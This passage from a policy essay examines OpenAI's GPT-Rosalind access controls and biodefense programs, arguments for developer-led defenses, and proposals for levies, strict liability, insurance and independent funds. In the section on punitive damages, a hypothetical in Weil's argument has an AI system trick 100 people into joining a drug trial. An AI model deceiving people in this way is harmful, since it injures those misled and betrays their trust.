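| Rosalind Research | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research; GPT-6 Rosalind Research for a limited set of organizations | Organizations that pass a further review | Separate approval for the newest model's use through other software |

GPT-Rosalind was at first open only to qualified business customers in the United States. OpenAI later accepted organizations from other countries and offered a managed workspace to those without one of its large business accounts. The model left preview on September 11, 2026. On October 15, in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, OpenAI announced sponsored access for academic laboratories at US universities.

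To get access, organizations must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have good internal oversight, and keep the model secure. During the preview, OpenAI expected applicants to have a way for staff to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person responsible for safety, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. Organizations could give access only to people with a defined need and had to remove it promptly when that need ended. The person applying also had to pass a government ID check and provide basic information about the organization.

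OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the current process for getting access. An employee authorized to represent the organization verifies its identity, describes the research and explains how the team will use the model. OpenAI then reviews the application and decides which level the organization qualifies for. If it approves the request, an owner or administrator of the organization's account accepts the terms and prices and activates the model. In large workspaces, administrators must then turn it on for approved users. Approval of one university laboratory doesn't cover all of the university's departments.

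These checks can show that an organization is real and has sensible rules. It's harder to know whether an applicant with a respectable project employs someone who wants to misuse the model, so OpenAI also monitors use and requires controls on insiders.

OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) bars even approved users from dangerous gain-of-function research, which alters a pathogen in ways that could make it more harmful, for example by helping it spread. Users may not design, plan, improve, carry out or troubleshoot such experiments. OpenAI takes its definition of this research from a US executive order, or from any government framework that replaces the order. A later administration could therefore narrow or widen the ban for OpenAI's users, including those in other countries.

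Approved organizations must also use GPT-Rosalind only for internal work, so they can't build it into a product for customers or give outsiders access through another service. This rule makes it harder for an unvetted person to reach the model through a vetted company. But it can be a problem for biodefense developers, who may want hospitals or DNA makers to use their tools. OpenAI hasn't made clear in its public instructions whether its biodefense partners get an exception.

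OpenAI reserves the right to narrow or revoke access as circumstances change. The contract for its general models, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, gives the clearest description of how this could work. Customers must report suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours. OpenAI can demand more information, add conditions, or suspend or end access without a refund, all "in its sole discretion". It can also change the terms after giving reasonable notice, which may be just posting the new version online. Customers who break the terms must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim as a result, though some government bodies are exempt.

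GPT-Rosalind customers may have different terms. If their terms are similar, OpenAI can act quickly when an account looks dangerous, which is an advantage over publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. But a health agency could also build its outbreak work around a model and then lose access because the company decides to end it. There is a separate dispute over whether a company should have the power to decide who counts as a trusted defender.

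OpenAI has kept adding to this system as the models have changed. On October 30, 2026, it published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, a safety document for the newest version. It covers the safeguards, the access rules and tests of biological ability, including virology troubleshooting and a screen for whether coronaviruses can enter cells.

### Rosalind Biodefense and its first partners

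On May 29, 2026, OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, which offers developers of protective tools free API access to GPT-Rosalind and help launching their tools. On the same day, OpenAI widened access to the model for selected US and allied government teams that work on public health or biodefense. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement that these teams would also get the model for free.

Universities, nonprofits, government-affiliated groups and small or midsized companies anywhere in the world can apply to OpenAI for sponsorship. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* lists suitable subjects, including outbreak modeling, disease surveillance, medical countermeasures and non-pharmaceutical interventions such as masks and cleaner air. Applicants explain the problem, why AI would help, what they plan to build and what success would look like. They also answer questions about biosecurity, access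 controls and whether their team is ready to do the work. OpenAI reviews proposals as they arrive and doesn't give detailed feedback on those it rejects.

The sponsorship became more useful on October 5, when published prices for GPT-Rosalind took effect. OpenAI hasn't stated the sponsorship's total value. In the application, it asks teams what they could accomplish with different levels of funding, but it promises only free model use and launch support.

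OpenAI gives priority to teams that plan to share their work widely. Sharing makes sense for an outbreak model that many health departments could use. It's more difficult for DNA screening, because a full account of what a screening tool misses could help someone evade it. OpenAI asks for both openness and security, but teams will sometimes have to choose between them.

Two of the first partners, Fourth Eon Biosecurity and SecureDNA, work on DNA screening. Fourth Eon is developing screening based on what a sequence would do, so that it can catch new designs that don't closely match a known threat. Gary Abel, its co-founder and chief scientist, said it would test GPT-Rosalind in a system that analyzes sequences and writes detailed threat assessments. The Decoder reported that both partners were already using the model, but Abel's statement that his company was "excited to test" it suggests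 that its work was at an earlier stage.

SecureBio Detection, which later received the OpenAI Foundation's grant, was also among the first partners. A model could help its analysts sort through suspicious sequences. Livermore joined the program to continue its countermeasure research.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a research center that does much of its work for the US government, plans to add GPT-Rosalind to a system for engineering proteins. It wants to screen altered enzymes faster, both to develop treatments and countermeasures and to study emerging biological threats. Threat research suits trusted access because a defender may need to ask the same questions as an attacker.

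The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organization that funds vaccine development, received access to GPT-Rosalind as part of its 100 Days Mission, an effort to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. At the time, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda had an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a kind of Ebola with no licensed vaccine. Buntz wrote that CEPI was using the model for its mission, including against this outbreak. OpenAI had said only that it was giving CEPI access and that CEPI's mission included the outbreak. It didn't claim that the model had helped design or test a vaccine.

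Government agencies were at an even earlier stage. OpenAI told Buntz that it had briefed the White House and several agencies and was preparing to bring in public health agencies. About a week earlier, President Trump had postponed an executive order that would have created a government process for reviewing the most powerful models before release. Buntz concluded that OpenAI was setting its own terms for early government access in biology.

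### The June 2026 action plan

On June 4, OpenAI published its biodefense action plan, which made these programs part of a broader strategy. The plan lists five actions, none with a budget, a deadline or a numerical target.

The first action is to equip defenders through trusted access. OpenAI promised to offer its biology models to government teams, national laboratories, universities, companies and nonprofits with enough expertise and oversight. For government users, it specified limited projects, authorized users, strong data protection and expert review of scientific results. This is the easiest action to check because much of it already existed. OpenAI had launched Rosalind Biodefense and its government program, and has since opened GPT-Rosalind to more organizations. But it didn't commit to a number of users or how quickly they would get access.

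The second action is to speed up medical countermeasures. OpenAI wants to support teams that can test a model's suggestions and turn the good ones into treatments or vaccines. It acknowledged that progress depends on laboratories, factories and hospitals. It asked governments to fund testing sites and strengthen manufacturing and delivery, which would leave public bodies with some of the most expensive work.

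The third is earlier warning. Models could help analysts examine metagenomic sequencing data, notice unusual patterns and combine information from clinics, farms and the environment. OpenAI wants these tools to strengthen existing public health agencies rather than replace them. It set no goal for how much earlier a system should detect an outbreak, whereas SecureBio's grant has a target and a deadline.

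The fourth action covers diagnostics, preparedness and response. OpenAI suggested using models to plan for emergencies, decide where supplies should go and predict how a disease might spread. It wants to test these uses in exercises, with experts checking whether they improve readiness. It also said AI may speed up work on respiratory protection and clean air, but the plan doesn't name a product, partner or quantity of equipment for either.

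For the fifth action, OpenAI promised to measure the dangers of its models and the benefits to defenders. It would run pilots, help develop shared tests, keep supporting independent evaluations, and publish general findings when they didn't create new risks. OpenAI wrote that people should judge its work by results such as stronger institutions, earlier warning and more effective countermeasures. That is a sensible standard, but OpenAI didn't give starting figures or say how much improvement would count as success. It asks more of teams applying to Rosalind Biodefense, who must say what success would look like.

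In October, OpenAI pledged a specific amount of credits to the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab for related work. The pledge makes part of OpenAI's strategy more concrete, although the amount doesn't measure what the lab will achieve.

When Rosalind Biodefense began, OpenAI's most concrete public result from a physical laboratory came from GPT-5, not GPT-Rosalind. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that an automated laboratory directed by GPT-5 had cut the cost of making proteins outside living cells by about 40%. Buntz points out that the figure reflects the whole system, including the robots, access to scientific literature and the people who prepared samples. Cheaper protein production could help develop countermeasures, but the experiment didn't test whether AI could help anyone detect an outbreak or deliver a vaccine sooner.

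## The case that developers should build the defenses themselves

OpenAI's programs rest on the view that AI developers should help protect society as a whole, besides making their own models safe. Supporters of this view have argued for it in pieces, across company plans, essays and interviews. Together, the pieces make roughly this argument:

1. Developers learn what a new model can do in biology before anyone else, because they test it while they train it.
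2. They own tools that could speed up defenders' work.
3. They have money and can commit it faster than a government can pass a budget.
4. The safeguards on one company's model don't restrict people who use another company's model.
5. The companies that add to the danger should therefore help build protection that works whichever model an attacker uses.

In its June 2026 action plan, OpenAI said it wants to build the strongest defenses with trusted partners "before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm".

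### Speeding up protection and delaying danger

The idea that people can make themselves safer by influencing which technologies come first is much older than AI. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds a possible early example in the Mohists, a school of thinkers in ancient China. They spread knowledge of defensive warfare to cities under attack, hoping to make wars of aggression impractical.

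The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its modern name, differential technological development, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought people probably couldn't prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but could affect how soon it arrived and what arrived before it. In biology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. OpenAI and its Foundation now say they want to support very similar defenses.

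In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues suggested delaying or halting technologies that increase a risk, and advancing defenses, safety features and safer substitutes. They compared this approach to climate policy, where developing low-emission technologies sooner can limit the harm. The approach works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives, and they concluded that both are sometimes possible. In the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), they suggested that the approach could guide corporate social responsibility as well as government funding and regulation.

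AI developers meet both conditions unusually well, since they can test a model before release and choose the release date. But they can also delay a dangerous model, and both Bostrom and Sandbrink's group wanted to delay dangerous technologies as well as accelerate defensive ones. OpenAI partly accepts this, having promised not to release a model with High capability until it is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Its biodefense programs, however, aim only to accelerate defenses.

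It can also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points out that even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side. He still considers vaccines protective overall, but he wants people with diverse views to reassess such judgments regularly and independently. A dual-use biology model is much harder to classify than a vaccine.

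Bostrom argued in his paper that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was worth developing early because it could help against other dangers. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as protective. An AI developer could use Bostrom's reasoning to present almost any improvement in its models as a contribution to defense.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

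Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, brought a version of the idea to technology founders. In November 2023 he published "My techno-optimism", a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin was enthusiastic about technology in general but wanted people to favor the kinds that make defense easier than attack. He calls this defensive acceleration, or d/acc, and the "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential.

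In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Filters and ventilation already slow the spread of disease in most buildings. A day after scientists identify the virus's genetic sequence, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. They put on masks when the testers find the virus and stay home if they test positive. About 60% of people do this, enough that each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, so the outbreak dies out. These measures would work the same way whether the virus came from an animal or from an attacker using any company's AI model.

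Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, soon launched a program inspired by the essay, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that interviewed Buterin. Matt Clifford, the incubator's co-founder, called defensive acceleration "one of the most important ideas in the world today".

However, Buterin's version of the argument only partly supports AI developers. He wants protection that doesn't depend on good people, or good AI systems, being in charge. He warns that when attack is easier than defense, someone may become everyone's protector and then stay in power permanently. GPT-Rosalind may be useful for defense, but it isn't decentralized, because a laboratory can use it only while OpenAI approves. An air filter, by contrast, keeps working whatever its manufacturer later decides. Buterin also worries that vaccines and other protective products lose public trust when they are proprietary, so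 he wants new ways to fund open ones.

Buterin, a prominent advocate of defensive technology, doesn't think it would always be enough. The objection he found most convincing was that superintelligence may be only a few years away, which could leave too little time to build defenses without also slowing the danger. His first answer is to make people and companies legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

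### Defensive co-scaling

Hannu Rajaniemi, co-founder of Red Queen Bio, took inspiration from Buterin but disagrees with him on two points. He doubts that anyone can build purely defensive technology first, because new defenses depend on general advances in AI. He also doubts that decentralization alone can keep defenders ahead. When he announced the company in November 2025, he called his alternative "defensive co-scaling".

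He argued that traditional biodefense dealt with threats that changed fairly slowly, on budgets that hardly grew. If AI makes new threats possible as fast as models improve, a flat budget will cover less of the danger every year. For example, if AI spending doubled annually while biodefense spending stayed the same, the ratio of biodefense to AI spending would fall to an eighth of its starting level in three years.

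Rajaniemi therefore wants to tie defense to the growth of AI. Red Queen Bio plans to prepare its countermeasures with leading models, so a better model or more computing power should improve the defenses too. He also wants funding for defense to grow with the AI industry. He doesn't expect governments to increase their budgets exponentially, but thinks they could create incentives for private spending, and he is borrowing ideas from catastrophe insurance. He thinks investors with enormous sums in AI won't tolerate an uninsured risk of a disaster as large as COVID.

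The argument against flat budgets is persuasive, but increasing budgets as fast as AI grows doesn't guarantee that protection will keep up. Suppose a vaccine takes two months to design and ten months to test and manufacture. An AI model that halves the design time shortens the total only from twelve months to eleven. Attackers also face slow laboratory work, but they don't need to run clinical trials or supply a whole country. Defenders could therefore fall behind even if both sides had equally good models.

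Rajaniemi's announcement also didn't include a ratio of defensive spending to AI spending, so it can't be used to check whether a developer is doing enough. The defenses would depend on the newest models, so companies that follow this strategy have a reason to want those models to keep improving, even though better models increase the threat.

### Zaremba and Kwon on resilience

Zaremba, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's resilience program, wrote that "no general purpose technology ever made itself safe." He compares AI with fire and electricity. Fire burned down cities until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire departments and building codes. He thinks the main difference with AI is speed. Societies took millennia to protect themselves from fire and decades to make electricity safe, but he expects them to have only years with AI.

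He put the point more bluntly in an interview with Heath (2026), *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*: "There is no way to align fire. There is no way to align electricity." Even if OpenAI made the safest models in the world, he said, people could still lose their jobs. By the same reasoning, people could still be harmed by a pathogen that someone made with another company's model.

The comparison with fire and electricity, however, overlooks that AI developers can train their models to refuse dangerous requests and can decide whether to release them. Zaremba isn't offering resilience as a replacement for alignment, but Heath thinks the word "resilience" presents AI's advance as inevitable, something for society to withstand. If developers can still choose how fast to proceed, society's need for defenses depends partly on their choices.

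Zaremba's examples also illustrate society's role more than that of inventors. Fire departments, independent testing laboratories and public investment did much of the work he describes. He told Heath that he was using *House on Fire*, the epidemiologist William Foege's memoir of the smallpox eradication campaign, as a guide for his own program. Public health agencies led that campaign. This history is consistent with Zaremba's view, since he asks for help from "many people and institutions", but it is little evidence that developers should lead.

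Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Seetharaman that the company invested in Red Queen Bio because "We want to increase the overall resilience of the overall ecosystem." Nielsen had already identified the same faith in technology, which he summarized as "the cure for technology is more technology", as an assumption behind differential technological development. He noted that it tends to shift power toward technical experts. Better vaccines and sensors often save lives, but they don't fix a shortage of nurses or a gap in the law on DNA screening.

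### What early knowledge can do

OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities throughout training, so it can learn about a new risk before any health agency does. But its public warning in June 2025, which Axios covered in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), came only 29 days before it released ChatGPT agent. Four weeks is enough time to brief officials but far too little to develop a vaccine or prepare a country's hospitals.

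A developer can know its model well without understanding public health. A test can show that a model gives good advice about virology experiments, but not which hospitals lack isolation rooms or whether people will agree to wear masks. OpenAI acknowledges that even its estimates of the danger depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, but argues that the stakes justify acting before those estimates are certain. To make up for what it doesn't know, it has consulted biosecurity experts and worked with the US and British government bodies that test AI. It also publishes findings about its models, leaving out details that could help attackers.

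Early knowledge of a threat is mainly a reason for developers to warn others quickly, because governments and other organizations can also act on a warning once OpenAI shares it. It is a stronger reason to support defenses directly when a finding is too dangerous to publish. A developer could then tell a company such as Red Queen Bio in confidence, and the company could start on a countermeasure without revealing the threat more widely. A government laboratory such as Livermore could also do this work.

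### Tools, money and speed

A better reason to involve developers is that they own their models. No government agency or charity can give a vaccine researcher a less restricted version of GPT-Rosalind unless OpenAI agrees. But the large AI companies don't own all the important tools. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes RFdiffusion3, a protein design model released by the University of Washington that can do work that previously required several specialized models. And people can install air filters and stockpile respirators without any AI model.

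The argument that developers have money to spend is easier to defend. According to NTI, AI companies were making significant investments in the life sciences while changes in US federal funding continued to cause disruption. A company can also act without waiting for lawmakers, which matters if Zaremba is right that there is little time. But he also describes resilience as "a permanent discipline", and a company can stop paying as quickly as it started. An outbreak detection network needs staff and supplies every year, even when its funder has other priorities.

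### Other companies' models

The strongest reason for societal biodefense is that no developer can control everyone else's models. Safeguards on frontier models are mostly voluntary, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. Even a careful company may fail to protect its own model. An OpenAI representative told Axios that the company needed "near perfection" in catching harmful use.

Protein language models, which learn patterns from known proteins and generate new ones, make the problem harder. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, a chatbot's filters can look for text about weapons, but researchers may not know from a protein model's output alone whether a new protein is dangerous. The article recommends resilience because the United States probably can't stop the technology. This is a good reason to build defenses outside the models, but it supports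 a government program just as well as a corporate one.

### Why developers would have a duty to help

The claim that developers *should* help also requires a moral reason. The most natural one is that a company owes something to the people it puts at risk. But this duty covers only the danger that AI adds. OpenAI points out in its action plan that many biological threats have other causes, including globalization and ecological change. For natural outbreaks, an AI developer has the same reason to help as any other wealthy company with useful tools.

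OpenAI describes a fairly modest role for itself. It says it "does not view biodefense as a technology problem alone". It offers to provide tools, evidence and support, and asks governments to identify the most important threats and make it easier for public agencies to buy new technology.

Having experts in public institutions check and use the developers' results would answer much of the objection that AI companies don't understand public health. But it would also make the developers' contribution depend on those institutions. A model that helps detect an outbreak a week earlier benefits people only if a health department has the staff to investigate and the authority to act.

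## The case that developers should pay and public bodies should decide

AI developers may owe society something for the danger they add, but that doesn't mean they should choose how to repay it. When a factory pollutes a river, the owner may have to pay for the cleanup, but a public agency decides how clean the water must be. On the same principle, developers would pay for biodefense, and governments or independent public bodies would decide what to buy.

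Few people argue both that AI developers should pay for biological defenses and that public bodies should control the spending, so the case for doing both has to draw on separate proposals. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for more investment in defenses but doesn't propose charging AI developers for it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants developers to bear the cost of the risks they create, mainly so that they will take fewer risks. People who propose taxing AI usually do so to help displaced workers.

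### Why public bodies should choose

Much of biodefense is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it. Wastewater testing that catches an outbreak early protects a whole city, but the laboratory can't charge each resident for that protection. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that markets supply too little of such goods because the supplier captures so little of the benefit.

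A generous company could fill part of that gap, but it would still lack legal authority. It can give a DNA manufacturer a better screening tool but can't make the manufacturer use it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to agree. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense cites a June 2026 open letter in which he and others supported mandatory screening and recordkeeping. Governments also license vaccines, and OpenAI's action plan looks to them to improve procurement and emergency manufacturing.

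The Commission's own list of investments includes working out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and which laboratory it came from. Companies are especially badly suited to this task. The findings could lead to sanctions or war, and other countries would have little reason to accept them from a business with products to sell. The Commission also notes that developers need information about biological threats that the government holds. Without it, a company could easily choose defenses against the wrong attack.

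Public bodies are also easier to hold accountable. A legislature can question an agency about a failed program and cut its budget, but the public has no such power over the OpenAI Foundation.

### Why voluntary money may not last

The Belfer Center's worry about relying on companies' voluntary restraint also applies to their biodefense gifts, because a board can change its priorities at any time. Even the jointly funded AI Safety Fund lost its outside manager, and the Frontier Model Forum now plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects.

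Defenses against biological threats need steady support. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) warns that surveillance systems, stockpiles and response capacity take years to build and can't be set up in a crisis. It adds that no actor can build this resilience alone.

If AI companies' share prices fell, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the shares Anthropic has promised to its public benefit fund could both lose value, leaving less money for grants. The danger wouldn't shrink by as much, because people could keep using open-weight models they had already downloaded, even if the developer went bankrupt.

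### A levy on revenue or computing

A compulsory levy would make the payments more predictable. If a government charged 0.5% of revenue, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would owe $100 million a year, nearly six times the OpenAI Foundation's single grant to SecureBio. Payments would rise with revenue, which would tie defense spending to the growth of AI, as Hannu Rajaniemi of Red Queen Bio wants, without waiting for investors to see the need. But payments would also fall in a bad year, so the fund would need a reserve.

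A government would also have to decide which developers pay. It could use the test Anthropic has suggested for deciding which developers safety laws should cover, though Anthropic doesn't propose a levy. The test would cover a company that trains models using more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. With a levy of 0.5% of revenue, a company earning just above $500 million would owe about $2.5 million.

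The alternative is a levy on the computing power used to train models. This would reach a developer that gives away powerful open-weight models and earns little from them. But Anthropic expects that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall, so the levy could miss some dangerous models. Specialized protein-design models, which can be small and earn little, might escape both kinds of levy. A levy on revenue is probably the better starting point because tax authorities already audit revenue.

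Neither version would measure danger well. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* describes the security risks of AI as a negative externality, a cost that falls on outsiders, and carbon pricing as one way to deal with such costs. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, explains why the comparison is difficult. A ton of carbon dioxide adds a fairly well-understood amount to climate risk, but nobody can say how much a particular decision by an AI laboratory adds to the risk of a catastrophe. Tech Policy Press' *Building an AI Superfund* draws on Vermont's Climate Superfund Act, under which companies responsible for more than about a billion metric tons of greenhouse gases pay a proportional share of the state's costs. Those shares depend on tons of emissions, and biological risk has no equivalent unit.

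A flat levy on revenue would charge a careful developer and a reckless one the same amount if they earned the same. It would raise money for defenses, but a government would need other rules to make the models safer.

Two American funds show how an industry can pay without controlling the spending. Congress created the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund in 1986 and authorized its use through the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. In the early 2020s oil companies paid 9 cents a barrel into it, whether or not they had spilled anything. The Coast Guard's National Pollution Funds Center manages the money. Whoever caused a spill is supposed to pay first. If nobody can identify them, or they can't or won't pay, the fund covers cleanup and damage claims, and the government then tries to recover the cost.

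The second fund compensates people injured by vaccines. Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, so the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries a tax of $2.25. People who believe a covered vaccine injured them file claims against the government, and special masters, who are officials of the US Court of Federal Claims, decide them. Manufacturers have no vote on the awards. In return for this system, Congress protected them from most injury lawsuits.

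AI developers might ask for the same bargain. OpenAI has already supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for mass harms, including those from biological weapons. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and show that it hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A legislature that wanted a levy could make payment a further condition.

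Both funds mainly pay after something has gone wrong, whereas a biodefense fund would have to spend most of its money in advance. That makes choosing projects harder. An oil spill has a known location and a cleanup bill, but officials preparing for an unknown pathogen must choose between better masks and faster vaccines without knowing which will be needed.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

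Weil would rather make developers pay for the harm they cause. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. If the developer had done the usual safety tests and someone still bypassed its safeguards, the victim would probably lose. Under strict liability, the rule for activities such as blasting with dynamite, the developer pays even if it was careful. Weil argues that this would push developers to look for new precautions, since following existing best practice would no longer protect them from liability.

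The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, applies this rule to harms such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, or more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months. Victims could recover the full amount from any frontier developer whose work contributed to the harm, and the developers would divide the cost among themselves. A company that released a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Ordinary users and businesses that built products on the model would be exempt from the new liability.

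The bill doesn't require insurance, which leaves a gap. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, a larger one costs it nothing extra. Weil wants developers to carry liability insurance, with the required amount rising as their models become more dangerous. A developer that couldn't find affordable insurance, or raise enough capital from investors to cover the risk itself, couldn't deploy the model.

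*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes a system in which the government would set the minimum insurance coverage and check that insurers can pay their claims. Insurers would base the price on a model's test results, the computing used to train it and how widely the developer plans to release it. They could also require safety measures as a condition of coverage. A major change, such as a new training run or the release of a model's weights, would lead to a new assessment. Developers whose models were hard to evaluate would pay more.

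Weil prefers insurers to auditors whom developers choose and pay, because an insurer that approves a dangerous developer may lose its own money. His precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products and began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned. Zaremba also draws a comparison with electricity, and Weil's history adds that it mattered who paid for mistakes. However, Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't make companies bear their costs unless the law first makes them liable.

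The scheme is weakest for pandemics. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than any insurer could pay. Weil accepts that such extreme risks would hardly affect premiums. In response, he mainly proposes awarding punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victims' losses, after near misses. In his example, an AI system tricks 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages total $10 million. If the jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, that risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million.

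Courts would have to depart from their usual practice to do this. They usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards many times larger than the harm, which in this example would be 200 times larger. The idea also depends on how often near misses happen. Weil estimates that if there were 1,000 for every catastrophe, punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum. If there were only 10, punitive damages probably wouldn't deter the most extreme risks.

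Biology may offer few near misses that could support a lawsuit, because a failed attempt to make a pathogen might injure nobody. After a successful attack, investigators might never learn which AI model the attacker had used, if any. Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace than climate damage. That is plausible for a cyberattack that leaves computer logs, but less plausible for a virus.

Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could raise the cost of insurance so much that it hurts the people it is meant to protect. SecureBio, the OpenAI Foundation's largest known biodefense grantee, proposes in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* rewarding developers with liability protection if they submit their models to testing and fix the risks found. Weil opposes such protection because it encourages companies to do only what earns it.

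### Sharing the cost of a catastrophe

The nuclear industry already insures itself collectively. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, US reactor operators must carry private insurance, which has been set at $500 million per site since 2024. If an accident costs more, every operator in the pool must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, the pool comes to about $15 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes sure operators have the required coverage. If damages exceed both the insurance and the pool, the operators owe nothing more and Congress decides what to do.

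Weil rejected the Act as a model for AI in 2024, largely because of that limit. He argued that regulators know how to make reactors safe but nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, so developers should keep bearing the risk. By 2026 he was recommending the shared payments as one way to cover larger harms. A proposal in Lawfare would similarly make frontier companies jointly responsible for damages that one of them couldn't pay, which would give each company a reason to watch the others.

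*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also proposes an insurer owned by the AI companies and catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These measures would bring in much more capital than insurers have, but still little compared with the cost of a pandemic. If ten AI companies each put in $1 billion, the pool would cover less than 0.1% of the estimated US cost of COVID-19.

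These arrangements would also do little to prepare for an attack. Price-Anderson's shared payments begin only after an accident, and damages go to victims. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests sending part of any punitive damages to an AI safety fund, but that money would arrive irregularly and only after someone had been hurt. He acknowledges that liability doesn't solve the shortage of public goods and recommends prizes and government subsidies for safety research. The same reasoning supports a levy for biodefense, even in a country with strict liability.

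### Pooled funds with independent selection

Developers can also give up control of their money voluntarily. OpenAI did so in another field in February 2026, when it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that the UK government's AI Security Institute created. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money won't influence the selection process and will pay for more of the projects that the fund has already vetted.

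The fund had a working process before OpenAI joined. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101, then outside experts and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the £27 million total. Governments, charities and other companies, including Anthropic and Microsoft, supplied the rest, so losing any one donor would not necessarily end the program.

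The separation isn't perfect. The advisory board named in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* includes a Google DeepMind scientist and Zico Kolter, a professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. It also includes Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero was among the first recipients. The advisers may have had no part in choosing grants, but a biodefense fund should publish its rules on when board members must step aside.

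A similar fund could support biodefense almost immediately, since it needs no new law. Developers could pay cash into it, and a panel of public health officials and scientists could choose the projects. The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab is fairly close to this model, though developers support it mainly with credits instead of cash. The panel would control how the money is spent, but the fund would still depend on gifts, which developers could stop making.

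### Slow agencies, diverted money and foreign developers

Public bodies can be slow, and public control doesn't guarantee good choices. The US government ran BioWatch for years despite its false alarms. The agencies that would have to judge AI-related threats are also stretched. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes the bodies that test AI in America, Britain and Europe as small teams that rely on outside expertise for their basic work.

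Better design can remove some of the delay. For emergencies, the Coast Guard can draw up to $50 million a year from the oil spill fund without a new vote in Congress. The Alignment Project made its first grants only about seven months after its launch. Large vaccine contracts would still take longer, so developers' voluntary grants would be useful in the meantime.

Governments can also cut or divert the money. Founders Pledge warns that political support for Britain's AI safety institutions has weakened and that a government could quickly dismantle them. A dedicated trust fund gives some protection, but Congress let the oil tax lapse for all of 2019. Money can sit unused, too. The vaccine fund holds more than $4 billion, but the law allows only eight special masters to hear claims. Perhaps the greatest risk is that a legislature would collect $100 million from AI developers and cut the ordinary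 biodefense budget by the same amount. The law could release the levy only if existing spending stayed level, but a later legislature could repeal that condition.

In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg proposes taxing AI use before deciding exactly how to spend the money on displaced workers. This seems unwise for biodefense, because politicians could more easily redirect money that had no settled purpose.

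Developers in other countries are harder to charge. The Future of Life Institute's bill would apply to any frontier developer whose model harmed a state's residents, wherever the company was based. But Weil points out that courts may struggle to collect from a company with few assets in the country, and he suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments. A levy could apply to all sales within a country, including foreign companies' sales, but it would raise nothing from foreign open-weight models that people download for free.

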